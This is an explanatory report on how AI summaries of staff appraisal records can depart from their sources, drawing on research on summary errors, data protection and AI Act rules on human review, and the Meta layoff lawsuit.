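# Checking AI Summaries Against the Underlying Records in Staff Appraisal

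## AI summaries in staff appraisal and the errors they make

A staff appraisal, or performance review, is an employer's periodic judgment of how well a person has done their job. Many employers hold one every year and use it to decide pay, promotion and sometimes dismissal. The judgment is based on written material: a manager's notes, comments from colleagues, earlier reviews and the employee's own account. Universities add student comments, and hospitals add feedback from other clinicians. Some employers now give this material to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to summarize in a paragraph or a page. A manager or committee reads the summary, and may or may not read the original material.

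In this report, the *source records* are the original texts being summarized. The *reviewer* is the manager, committee member or HR officer who reads the summary and has a say in the outcome. The *appraised person* is the employee whose work is being appraised. A *claim* is a single statement in a summary that someone could check on its own against the records.

### Where the summary enters

Appraisal systems differ, but in the usual cycle, records accumulate over the year, such as a thank-you from another team, a note after a difficult meeting, or a complaint. Near the end of the year, the employee writes a self-assessment, a few colleagues give feedback when asked, and the manager writes a review, normally with a proposed rating. Managers from the same department then hold a calibration meeting to compare and adjust ratings across employees, so that staff with a strict manager are not at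 a disadvantage to those with a lenient one. Senior managers or a committee use the adjusted ratings to decide on raises, promotions and, for the lowest-rated employees, warnings or dismissal.

The manager may read a summary while writing the review, and the calibration meeting may have one for each person under discussion. A manager who has worked with an employee for a year will probably notice if the summary gets them badly wrong. Most people in the meeting have never worked with the employee and can check the summary only against the records, if they have them. In March 2024, Dave Zielinski reported for SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, that the consulting firm Accenture would soon introduce a summary tool for calibration meetings. The tool was to draw on feedback, recognition and performance against objectives.

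Personio, a German HR software company, says its AI summaries of an employee's performance draw on the previous 12 months of manager reviews (if the manager has shared them), peer reviews, upward reviews (those that staff write about their boss), feedback the employee received, and performance notes. The summaries leave out numerical ratings, self-reviews, and anything the viewer doesn't have permission to see. The software needs at least three items to produce a summary. The manager sees the summary in a side panel while writing the review, sorted by theme, and can click a theme to open the records behind it.

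Personio's summary gives the most weight to the most recent manager review, followed by upward reviews, peer reviews, continuous feedback, notes and older manager reviews, with newer material ahead of older throughout. Personio's reason is that a manager's review already combines many observations about the person. This is reasonable, but it means that a manager writing this year's review reads a summary in which last year's review carries the most weight. The summary also leaves out self-reviews, so if the employee has explained why something went wrong and nobody else wrote the explanation down, the summary cannot include it. Because a summary can be based on as few as three items, a single remark can make up a third of the evidence.

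The main argument for AI summaries is that they save managers time. Jeff Smith, head of product at the HR software company 15Five, asked SHRM's readers to imagine a manager with 13 direct reports and 13 reviews to write from a blank page. Smith also argued that managers who write from memory lean on the last few weeks and on their own habits as raters, and that a tool that brings in the whole year's comments could correct some of that. This second argument deserves attention even though it comes from a vendor. An AI summary should therefore be compared with a busy manager's recollection, which also contains errors. Even enthusiasts in 2024 wanted the summaries checked. Bryan Ackermann of the consulting firm Korn Ferry advised treating the output as a working draft and reviewing it for inaccuracies, balance and biased language.

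There are few good figures on how common the practice is. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reported in October 2026 that 33% of the 1,000 managers in a commercial survey by Headway had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. A similar survey a year earlier found that 41% had used it to draft or revise a review. The questions differ, so the apparent fall may mean nothing. Neither survey counted summaries separately, so the 33% includes both managers who asked a chatbot to polish two sentences and managers who read nothing but a generated digest. The figure supports little more than the view that AI is now an ordinary part of appraisal in many offices.

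### How a fluent summary can depart from its records

To make a summary, the software gives the model the records and an instruction, such as to set out the main themes. The model then produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the records, the instruction and the text so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The records strongly influence these probabilities, which is why most of a typical summary is right. But the patterns the model learned in training and the wording of the half-finished sentence also influence them. After "Colleagues report that she", for example, a description of a habit is a more natural continuation than a description of a single event in March. The basic procedure doesn't check finished claims against the records, and an unsupported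 sentence reads as smoothly as a supported one.

*Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews* (2021) describes a model that summarized large numbers of product reviews, well before chatbots were in common use. Its error analysis found that the model had trouble with phrases such as "some users" and "a few customers", especially for complaints that only a few people had made. Such reviews were hard to find among the many in training, and the model came to rely on the words it had just generated instead of the reviews. Systems on sale now are far stronger, but the difficulty still matters because a phrase like "some users" makes a claim about how many people said something, and the model had not been asked to count them.

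Errors in summaries fall into three groups. A *fabrication*, often called a hallucination, describes something that appears nowhere in the source records, such as praise for leading a project that no record mentions. A *mischaracterisation* changes the meaning, frequency, strength or context of something that is in the records. An *omission* is something important in the records that the summary leaves out.

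Suppose one colleague writes that one deadline slipped after a supplier failed, and the summary reads, "Colleagues report that she often misses deadlines."

The sentence differs from the record in three ways. It attributes one person's criticism to several people, which makes it look like a shared opinion. It uses "often" for something that happened once, which makes an event look like a trait. It also omits the supplier, so a delay with an outside cause reads as her fault. Any one of these changes might pass as ordinary compression, but together they produce a claim that the colleague who wrote the comment would not recognise and that could prevent someone from being promoted.

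This is a mischaracterisation, partly because the summary omits the supplier. It can be harder to catch than a fabrication. A reviewer who suspects a fabrication can search the file, find nothing and settle the matter. Searching this file for "deadline" turns up a real comment about a real delay, so the reviewer may well conclude that the summary is sound. Only someone who reads the whole comment and counts how many others like it there are will see the problem.

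### Evidence of distortion

Few studies have directly tested AI summaries of staff files. The closest evidence comes from summaries of product reviews, scientific papers and social care records, and it is relevant to different parts of the deadline example.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California San Diego, found that AI summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the models tested. An earlier draft, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. The team had each model summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled every original and every summary as positive, neutral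 or negative. The team counted the sentiment as changed when the two labels differed.

That measure is coarse, as the draft's breakdown shows. Outright reversals were rare. Between 1.4% and 2.2% of the review summaries went from negative to positive, and between 0.2% and 1.8% went from positive to negative. The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral, so the summaries tended to mute praise. In the interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions.

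One case in the draft closely resembles the missed deadline. A customer who is returning a tablet despite liking its apps and price writes that it has "connection issues from time to time" and that they still enjoy it most of the time. The summary from GPT-3.5-turbo lists connection issues as a drawback but omits "from time to time" and the remark about enjoying the tablet. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. One could defend the summary, since the customer did return the tablet, but it leaves out how often the problem occurred and much of what the customer thought. In a staff file, the same kind of omission would make an occasional lapse look like a constant one.

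The draft also tested whether summaries drew more heavily on the beginning of their source. It compared each summary with the beginning, middle and end of the source and counted cases in which the summary matched the beginning clearly more closely than the middle. The rate was 5.94% in the draft and 10.12% in the published version, which included more models. If an appraisal tool lists records by date or weight, its summaries may similarly overrepresent the comments listed first.

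Another figure from this study has been repeated more widely than the rest, usually with the wrong description. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly reported that the models hallucinated 60% of the time when users asked questions about the reviews. The published figure, 60.33%, comes from a separate task that involved no summaries. Alessa and colleagues showed models descriptions of news events from after the end of their training data, along with negated copies, and asked whether each was true. In the draft's table, the three models wrongly rejected 25%, 65% and 91% of the genuine items. The average of those is exactly 60.33%, so the figure probably reflects how often models took real news for false. One small model that answered "false" to nearly everything accounts for much of it. The figure does not measure how often a summary of a given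 text contains invented material.

The study's test on human readers is more relevant. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read reviews of products such as headsets and radios, either in the original or as AI summaries. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. (Headlines reported this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%.) The researchers had picked examples with extreme changes of framing, which made up a percent or two of review summaries in the draft. The experiment therefore shows that a badly slanted summary can strongly influence a reader, but it doesn't estimate the effect of an average one. Choosing a headset is also very different from judging a colleague, and the models were small or old, among them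 GPT-3.5-turbo. Alessa, the first author, said such shifts could matter more for students' profiles in school admissions, which is a closer parallel to appraisal.

A summary can broaden a claim as well as change its tone. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models produced from 200 abstracts in scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three kinds of broadening, in which a finding about particular or counted people becomes a statement about a whole category, a past-tense result ("did not increase") becomes a present-tense one ("does not increase"), or a description becomes a recommendation. All three can occur in summaries of staff records. "Colleagues report" refers to a category without giving a number, "misses deadlines" turns a past event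 into a general present-tense claim, and a suggestion of closer supervision would turn a finding into advice that no colleague gave.

The study compared each summary with the original text, whether or not the text's own conclusions were justified. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 were coded as containing a generalised conclusion. When the models were simply asked to summarise the same abstracts, the number was 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 46 for DeepSeek. The range of 26–73% that press accounts tend to quote is the excess over the original 20, across these three models and several prompts. Claude models did best, with no statistically significant difference from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries still had 40 generalised conclusions against the abstracts' 20, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064).

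In one example from the study, a trial had found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two specified weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, whether or not they were taking certain other treatments. The drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called it an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary left out every qualification, just as the supplier was left out of the comment about the deadline.

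In this study, asking the model to be careful mostly backfired. With the added instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing", the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled overall. The rate rose from 46 to 87 in 100 for DeepSeek and from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the cause may resemble what happens when people are told not to think of something, but they did not test this. In the San Diego draft, a prompt that warned against omissions and changes of sentiment barely affected one Llama model's rate of changed sentiment, which went from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews. A vendor's assurance that its prompt forbids invention should therefore count for little without test results for the particular model.

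Generalised conclusions were 76% less likely when the model's temperature was set to zero than when it was set to 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Reviewers who use a packaged HR product will seldom have access to this setting, but the employer can ask the vendor about it.

Peters and Chin-Yee also included a human comparison, which most studies of this kind lack. Expert summaries of the same medical articles, written for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*, did not differ significantly from the originals, while summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had almost five times the expert summaries' odds of containing a generalised conclusion. Those experts wrote for other experts and had time to do it properly. A manager with many reviews to write in a week would set a lower standard for comparison. Scientific papers are also carefully qualified, whereas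 an appraisal file contains hasty comments by different people. Merging many comments requires some generalisation, so any sentence of an appraisal summary may overgeneralise, but the study's percentages do not apply to appraisals.

### What a summary leaves out, and for whom

When a summary omits something, the reviewer has no claim to check. The design of *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) makes it the best evidence on omissions. Rickman, at the London School of Economics, took social workers' written descriptions of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a second version of each, changing only the gender. Four models then summarised both versions at six different lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Any systematic difference between the summaries of men and women therefore had to come from the model.

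Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women on any measure, but Google's Gemma did. Its summaries of men contained 15,065 words about physical health, about 5% more than the 14,391 for women. They used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex", typically of a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women. The difference is clearer in paired sentences than in the counts. In one pair, the man's summary included a hospital visit after a fall and treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the summary for a woman with an identical record described a fall and "subsequent health complications". In another pair, the man was described as having a complex medical history and the woman as living alone in a town house.

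Rickman then asked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for men or omitted them for women. A search for 54 medical terms in all four models' summaries found 18 cases in which a summary contained a diagnosis that the original lacked. With so few inventions, omission must account for most of the difference.

The study covered care assessments of 200 to 500 words and models from 2024 or earlier, and one of the two newer models passed. It therefore does not establish that appraisal summaries treat women differently, or in which direction. The problem for the reviewer still carries over to appraisal, because someone who compared the woman's summary with her record line by line would find every statement true. The distortion appears only when her summary is compared with that of a man with the same record. Such a difference would do harm in a calibration meeting, where managers use these summaries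 to rank people against each other.

### How often models err when they summarise

All the models in the studies above have had successors, so these error rates describe older models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper by researchers at the University of Waterloo, the software company Vectara and elsewhere, found that language models still often added unsupported or contradictory statements even when given the source text. Rates in the accompanying *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) ranged from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B.

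Vectara rebuilt its public ranking in late 2025 using more than 7,700 harder articles, some of them very long, from fields such as law, medicine, finance and education. It instructed each model to use only the given passage, infer nothing and keep the tone. A detection program then scored every summary, and a score below 0.5 out of 1 counted as a hallucination. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (February 2026) had models explore company filings, behavioural data and hospital records on their own and write down what they found, then measured the share of findings that the data could not support.

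| Model | Rate | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | summaries | Vectara |
| GPT-5 | above 10% | summaries | Vectara |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 10% | summaries | Vectara |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | summaries | Vectara |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.61% | single findings | *Hunt Instead of Wait* |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.95% | single findings | *Hunt Instead of Wait* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.08% | single findings | *Hunt Instead of Wait* |

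A low error rate per claim can produce a much higher error rate per summary. If a summary contains ten claims and each has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, about one summary in ten will contain at least one unsupported claim. At 4% per claim, about one in three will. A vendor that advertises an error rate of 1% should therefore say whether that is per claim or per summary. The rate per summary is the one that matters to the person being appraised, because a single false claim can be enough to harm their appraisal.

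Neither test uses text that closely resembles a staff file. Vectara's articles are mostly finished prose by one writer. Vectara also sells software that detects and corrects hallucinations, so it has an interest in the problem looking large, and its detector makes mistakes. It did find that hallucination rates rise with the length and difficulty of the text, so summaries of long staff files are likely to contain more errors. The more powerful "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, did no better than small, cheap ones in this ranking, and several did worse, so paying for the strongest model does not guarantee a faithful summary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models during 2026, and a reviewer often cannot tell which model produced a summary. Personio, for instance, does not name the model in its description of its summaries.

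Both tests check for unsupported statements but not omissions. A summary with three true but trivial sentences about an employee would get a perfect score even if it left out the one comment that should have decided her appraisal.

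## What the law and employers' own rules ask of the reviewer

A manager who signs an appraisal after reading only an AI summary has formally made the decision, but data protection law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California can still treat it as the machine's if the manager added too little to it. To avoid that, the reviewer needs the authority to depart from the summary, enough understanding to know when to do so, and a real influence on the outcome. None of these laws explicitly requires the reviewer to open the source records, although official texts in the EU and California come close.

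### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Dismissal clearly meets that test, and a refused promotion or a lost bonus probably does too. An employer may fully automate such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis in employment, because staff can seldom refuse their employer freely.

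Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision can still count as "solely" automated under Article 22 even if a manager clicks "approve". Human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. According to the guidelines, that person "should consider all the relevant data". The guidelines were not written with AI summaries in mind, and they do not bind courts. Still, a colleague's comment is clearly relevant to an employee's appraisal, and a reviewer who reads a paraphrase of it has considered it only at second hand.

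The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similarly strict view in April 2023. Uber had cut off several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court held that Uber had not shown the staff's part to be much more than symbolic. Uber had to show what its staff did, not just that they had taken part. A fraud alert is very different from a summary of peer feedback, but this burden of proof would matter in an appraisal case too.

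In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some outputs that a human uses afterwards. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, but SCHUFA declined to give the details and argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection, because if only the bank's step counted, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation and the bank would not have the information to give one.

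Suppose a manager reads that an employee "often misses deadlines", opens nothing else and lowers her rating. If the rating determines her pay or her job, the effect is significant enough for Article 22. It is less clear that a summary resembles a credit score, because a bank can compare a score with a cut-off, while a manager has to work out what prose implies for a rating. An employer could also point out that *SCHUFA* involved two separate companies. In appraisal, the employer both holds the records and makes the decision, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise in the same form. However, the Court gave "decision" a broad meaning, and a summary that ends with a suggested rating functions almost like a score. A summary that only groups comments by theme is further from the ruling, but a manager who treats it as the whole file could still bring it within the Court's reasoning.

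Whether managers' ratings "draw strongly" on the summaries depends on what managers do in practice, so an employer can partly test this by comparing final ratings with those the summaries suggested or implied. If the two almost never differ, managers may be following the summaries, although accurate summaries would also produce frequent agreement.

The reviewer's other knowledge of the employee also matters. A manager can draw on a year of working with the employee even without opening a record, but others in the calibration meeting may have only the summary. If they all read it quickly, the manager's decision could still be a human one, while the meeting's decision could be automated in substance.

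### The British and Californian tests

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and the legal definition lists performance at work as an example. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying whether particular kinds of case involve meaningful human involvement.

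British law is more permissive than EU law about fully automated decisions. An employer may make most significant decisions by machine alone if it tells the person, hears their side, and lets them contest the decision and have a human review it. Tighter limits remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health information. These limits could easily affect appraisals, since a comment about missed work may well mention an illness.

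California's privacy regulator has written the most exact definition of human involvement. Its regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant matters, including pay, promotion and dismissal. They apply to businesses above certain thresholds, which have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output without *human involvement*. To meet that standard, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with "any other information that is relevant to make or change the decision", and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

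On an ordinary reading, the peer comments behind a summary are relevant information, so a manager who ignores them fails the test. The employer would then have to give staff advance notice, explain how it uses the technology and, in some cases, let them opt out. An employer might reply that the summary already conveys the comments, or that the manager's own experience of the employee is the other information. The first reply is weaker, because someone who has read only a summary cannot know whether it conveys the comments, and the care records and scientific papers discussed earlier show how much a summary can leave out. No court has yet considered the wording, but it comes closer than anything in EU or British legislation to requiring the reviewer to look beyond the output.

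Human involvement does not protect an employer from a discrimination claim. Separate rules from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, also cover systems that only help a person make an employment decision. *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*, by Carlton Fields, describes these rules as forbidding automated systems that disproportionately affect people because of disability or sex, even unintentionally. If a summary tool left more out of women's files than men's, as Google's Gemma did with care records in Rickman's study, the employer could be liable for that pattern even if a manager reviewed each summary carefully enough to satisfy the privacy rule.

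### Whether a feedback summary is "high-risk" in the EU

Unlike the rules above, which concern decisions, the EU's AI Act regulates the tools, and its heaviest duties apply to those it classes as high-risk. Under point 4(b) of Annex III, these include systems intended for decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of work, and systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The Act can also cover American and British employers, because it applies when people use a system's output in the EU, as the law firm Faegre Drinker points out in *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026).

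The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, gives the fullest official reading of point 4(b). It does not mention summaries of staff feedback, so both sides have to argue from its general tests and examples.

Putting a manager in charge of an AI tool is not enough to take it out of the high-risk class, because the European Commission holds that classification depends on the tool's purpose. In the Commission's view, a system "makes" decisions even when a person formally decides but "significantly relies" on the output. A system that evaluates workers also falls under point 4(b) whether or not the result affects their pay or hours. The Commission's examples include AI-generated appraisals and performance assessments that go directly into employee files. A summary of an employee's strengths and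 weaknesses, saved to her file before her review, fits that description well.

A vendor can reply that its tool falls under one of the exemptions in Article 6(3). The two most relevant cover a *narrow procedural task*, such as sorting documents, and a *preparatory task*, such as indexing or searching. The vendor would argue that the colleagues did the evaluating when they wrote their comments, and that the software only put the results in order. In an example from the draft that helps the vendor's case, a manufacturer's system collects attendance records that employees entered themselves, arranges them in monthly reports and sends these to managers, who do their own evaluations. The Commission treats this system as exempt because it gives no scores or recommendations and flags nobody.

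The comparison works only if the summary contains no new judgment. Attendance figures mean the same in a monthly report as in the timekeeping system, but the summary in the deadline example contained a judgment of the employee that no human had made. Even an accurate summary involves choices about which comments to include. The Commission would not treat a system as narrow and procedural if it ranks its input or labels some of it less useful, and Personio's tool, for example, gives a manager's review more weight than a peer's. The Commission also would not treat a system as preparatory if it produces a specific evaluation of the case rather than general background information.

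A feedback summary may not qualify for any of the exemptions if it involves profiling. A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its purpose falls under Annex III, even if its task is otherwise narrow or preparatory. The European Commission considers a system to be profiling if it processes personal data automatically in order to evaluate something personal, such as performance at work. Feedback summaries involve automated processing of personal data, so the dispute is about whether their aim is to evaluate. It is plausible that a tool that reproduced comments word for word under headings wouldn't evaluate anyone, but this is much harder to argue for a tool that turns them into "strengths" and "areas for improvement". On balance, most summaries written for an appraisal look high-risk under the draft, particularly since the Commission wants the exemptions interpreted narrowly.

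In another of the Commission's examples, an assistant that polishes a promotion report is exempt if the manager has already decided on the recommendation and rating and the software changes neither. The Commission also includes systems that match conclusions to the evidence behind them among those that improve finished human work. A program that checks a manager's completed review against the staff file might therefore be exempt, while one that summarises the file for the manager beforehand is not.

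The vendor itself assesses whether its tool is exempt, so a buyer should ask for its reasoning. Faegre Drinker advises companies that rely on an exemption to write down why the tool's output cannot materially shape decisions. A vendor that advertises better-informed promotion decisions will have trouble explaining this. The makers of general chatbots may never have intended them for appraisals. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that repurposes such a chatbot for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties.

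The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators are likely to follow the Commission's approach.

### What high-risk status would add

The duties for high-risk systems were to begin in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include appraisal software, as Addleshaw Goddard explained when the change was still provisional. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

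Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly about design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. These requirements cover what the overseer is able to do, so a vendor might meet much of them with good instructions, a warning and an edit button, while a manager in a hurry could still accept every summary without checking it against its sources.

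Article 26 sets out the employer's own duties. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them in it. Support arguably includes time, since a manager with one afternoon to write 13 reviews has the authority to check the records but no practical chance of doing so. The employer must also inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. Where it controls the system's input, it must make sure the input is relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose, which may be difficult if three comments represent a year's work.

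Article 26 also requires employers to follow the provider's instructions for use, which could turn a vendor's advice into a legal duty. If the instructions for a high-risk summary tool tell managers to compare each summary with the source records, an employer whose managers never do so is not using the tool as instructed. HR departments should therefore look for such instructions before they buy a tool, and decide whether their managers could follow them.

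### What one university reserves for people

Employers can set stricter rules than the law does. The University of Iowa drew up rules for faculty reviews in 2025, and two versions are on its Faculty Senate's website. Both let reviewers use AI to summarise but hold them responsible for the content. They differ in what they reserve for humans.

An earlier version of the University of Iowa's rules, *Guidelines for Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Faculty Reviews*, reserves "critical evaluation, judgment, and final approval" to faculty members. A reviewer could satisfy that by reading a summary, thinking hard about it and signing. The version marked final, *Guidelines for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Faculty Reviews*, adds comprehension and contextualisation to the list. Both are harder to achieve from a summary alone. To put a colleague's article or a critical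 comment in context, a reviewer has to know what surrounded it, which summaries often leave out.

Other changes point in the same direction. The final version changes reviewers' permitted use of AI from "drafting" to "revision" and lets departments vote on the use of AI in their reviews. It also limits reviewers to two approved tools, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT Edu under the university's licences, where the earlier version said only that approved tools "include" them.

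The final text is not entirely consistent, however. Its examples of acceptable use still include a tool that finds themes and patterns across several works of scholarship, although finding the themes in a body of work is a large part of comprehending it. The other example, turning a reviewer's bulleted notes into prose, is much safer because the reviewer has already done the reading and can recognise a mistake. The guidelines also make comprehension a faculty "responsibility" but do not specify what a reviewer must read to meet it. A department that wants its reviewers to open the underlying work would have to add that rule itself.

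### The Meta lawsuit and the problem of proof

On 13 July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company over its plan to lay off about 8,000 people. They allege that Meta used several AI-assisted systems to score, rank and select staff, and that these systems disadvantaged people who had taken medical or family leave. According to *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026), the employees claim in their complaint that many of the scores could not build up while someone was away. The case is mostly about measurements such as keystrokes and the use of AI tools, and only marginally about summaries, though the complaint also names AI-assisted performance review tools.

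Meta denies the allegations. One of its HR directors declared that human leaders had chosen whom to lay off using documented, neutral criteria, and that AI had made none of the selections (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). The criteria included job level, location, skills and past performance ratings.

Past ratings would need a closer look in any case that did involve summaries. A manager might give an employee a low rating because of a faulty AI summary, and a year later a director might select the employee for redundancy because of that rating. The director could truthfully say that a person had made the decision on a neutral criterion, and nothing in the rating would show that AI had contributed to it. There is no public evidence that this happened at Meta, but the example shows that "people decided" can be a true statement even when an AI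 error influenced the decision.

On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs temporarily. He found "serious questions going to the merits", according to the law firm Manatt in *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, but held that money could later remedy most of the harms. He treated the immigration status of four workers on Meta-sponsored visas as a possible exception, and ordered the company to explain how it had selected them.

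The workers' main difficulty was evidence. Orrick wrote that they "were not in the rooms where it happened", as Wiessner (2026) quotes in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*. Because they could not rebut Meta's account, he felt bound to accept it at that stage. In Amsterdam, Uber lost because it could not show what its reviewers had done. The laws and the stages of the two cases differ, but an employee's chances depend heavily on which side has to prove how the human review went.

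Meta opposed a longer-lasting injunction in August, arguing that the workers could get everything they sought in arbitrations they had already filed (MLex, *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees*, 2026). At the hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the workers were unlikely to get the injunction. The evidence had not persuaded him that they would probably win, and he thought their claims better suited to arbitration, where they could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs (Miller, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, 2026). Arbitration is confidential, so the public may never learn what part AI played in the layoffs.

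### Whether the reviewer must open the sources

The California regulation and the EU data protection guidelines give the best grounds for saying that a reviewer must go beyond the summary, but neither settles how far. If "all the relevant data" means every comment in the file, the reviewer has to read everything and the summary saves no time. If the reviewer may open only the records behind claims that affect the rating, the summary remains useful, but the reviewer will not see comments it left out. A regulator could reasonably choose either rule, or require a full reading only when someone's job is at stake. The Commission's draft does not answer the question because it deals only with classification. Guidance on the duties themselves was still to come when *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) described the draft.

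How to prove human review is just as unsettled. Software can log when a manager opened a comment, but not whether the manager read it or gave it any weight. A short written reason for the rating, citing particular records, would be better evidence of human judgment, though a language model could write that too.

The law also tends to refer to "the decision", although an appraisal contains several. A manager may read every comment and propose a good rating, and a calibration meeting that has seen only the summary may then lower it. The file would show a careful human review, but by someone whose conclusion was overruled. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, a court should look at the step that determined the outcome, which in this case was the meeting. An employer that asks only its managers to check the records may therefore have given that duty to the wrong people.

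## Keeping the records and deciding who may see them

To check a summary, the person responsible needs source records that still exist and permission to open them. An engineering college in Texas runs a system that meets both conditions, and its designers have published an unusually detailed account of it.

### The Texas A&M system

The College of Engineering at Texas A&M University has about 25,000 students, who write far more comments about their instructors than administrators could read. In *Teaching at Scale*, Chamberland, Carlisle and colleagues (2025) describe how the college uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarise these comments. The system processed 141,512 comments from 10,733 course sections in the 2023–24 academic year, and 124,390 from 10,995 sections the following year.

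Scripts first clean up the text and search it for the instructor's name. They use approximate matching, which tolerates a few wrong letters, so they also catch misspellings and some nicknames. They replace every match with the same gender-neutral name, "Jordan Taylor". This protects the instructor's privacy and keeps a name that suggests a gender or an ethnicity from influencing the model. But the paper describes this replacement only for names, and a comment that calls the instructor "she" would still reveal the instructor's gender.

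The scripts then collect the comments for each instructor and section. The system groups them by topic, such as the clarity of lectures or the organisation of the course, summarises each group, and combines these into a higher-level summary. Working in stages is meant to keep minor topics from being lost, but it also adds a chance for error because the final summary is based on other summaries rather than the comments themselves. It is unclear how separate the stages are in practice. The college made 5,375 calls to the model in 2023–24, about one for every two sections, which suggests that a single call often does several steps. Small sections with few responses get no summary.

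Comments that contain hate speech, personal attacks or harassment go to administrators for review and stay out of the summary. The college stores each finished summary for the faculty member's evaluation report, and instructors and reviewers can still open the original comments.

Chamberland and colleagues checked the summaries informally. In early trials, they compared the summaries with ones written by human readers and found broadly the same main themes. They also compared random samples of the summaries with the comments and judged them reasonably faithful. Most of the instructors who gave feedback considered the summaries faithful, and none reported a significant inaccuracy, though some found the wording blunt.

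The paper doesn't give a measured error rate. It doesn't state how many summaries the team compared, what counted as an error or how many errors they found. Comparing main themes is also a lenient test. "Colleagues report that she often misses deadlines" would pass, because deadlines are a theme of the original comment too. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since an instructor has to compare the summary with the comments to find a mistake, and has little reason to report a summary that leaves out a criticism. If each call produced one summary and 1% of them were seriously wrong, there would be about 50 bad summaries a year, and they could easily all go unreported.

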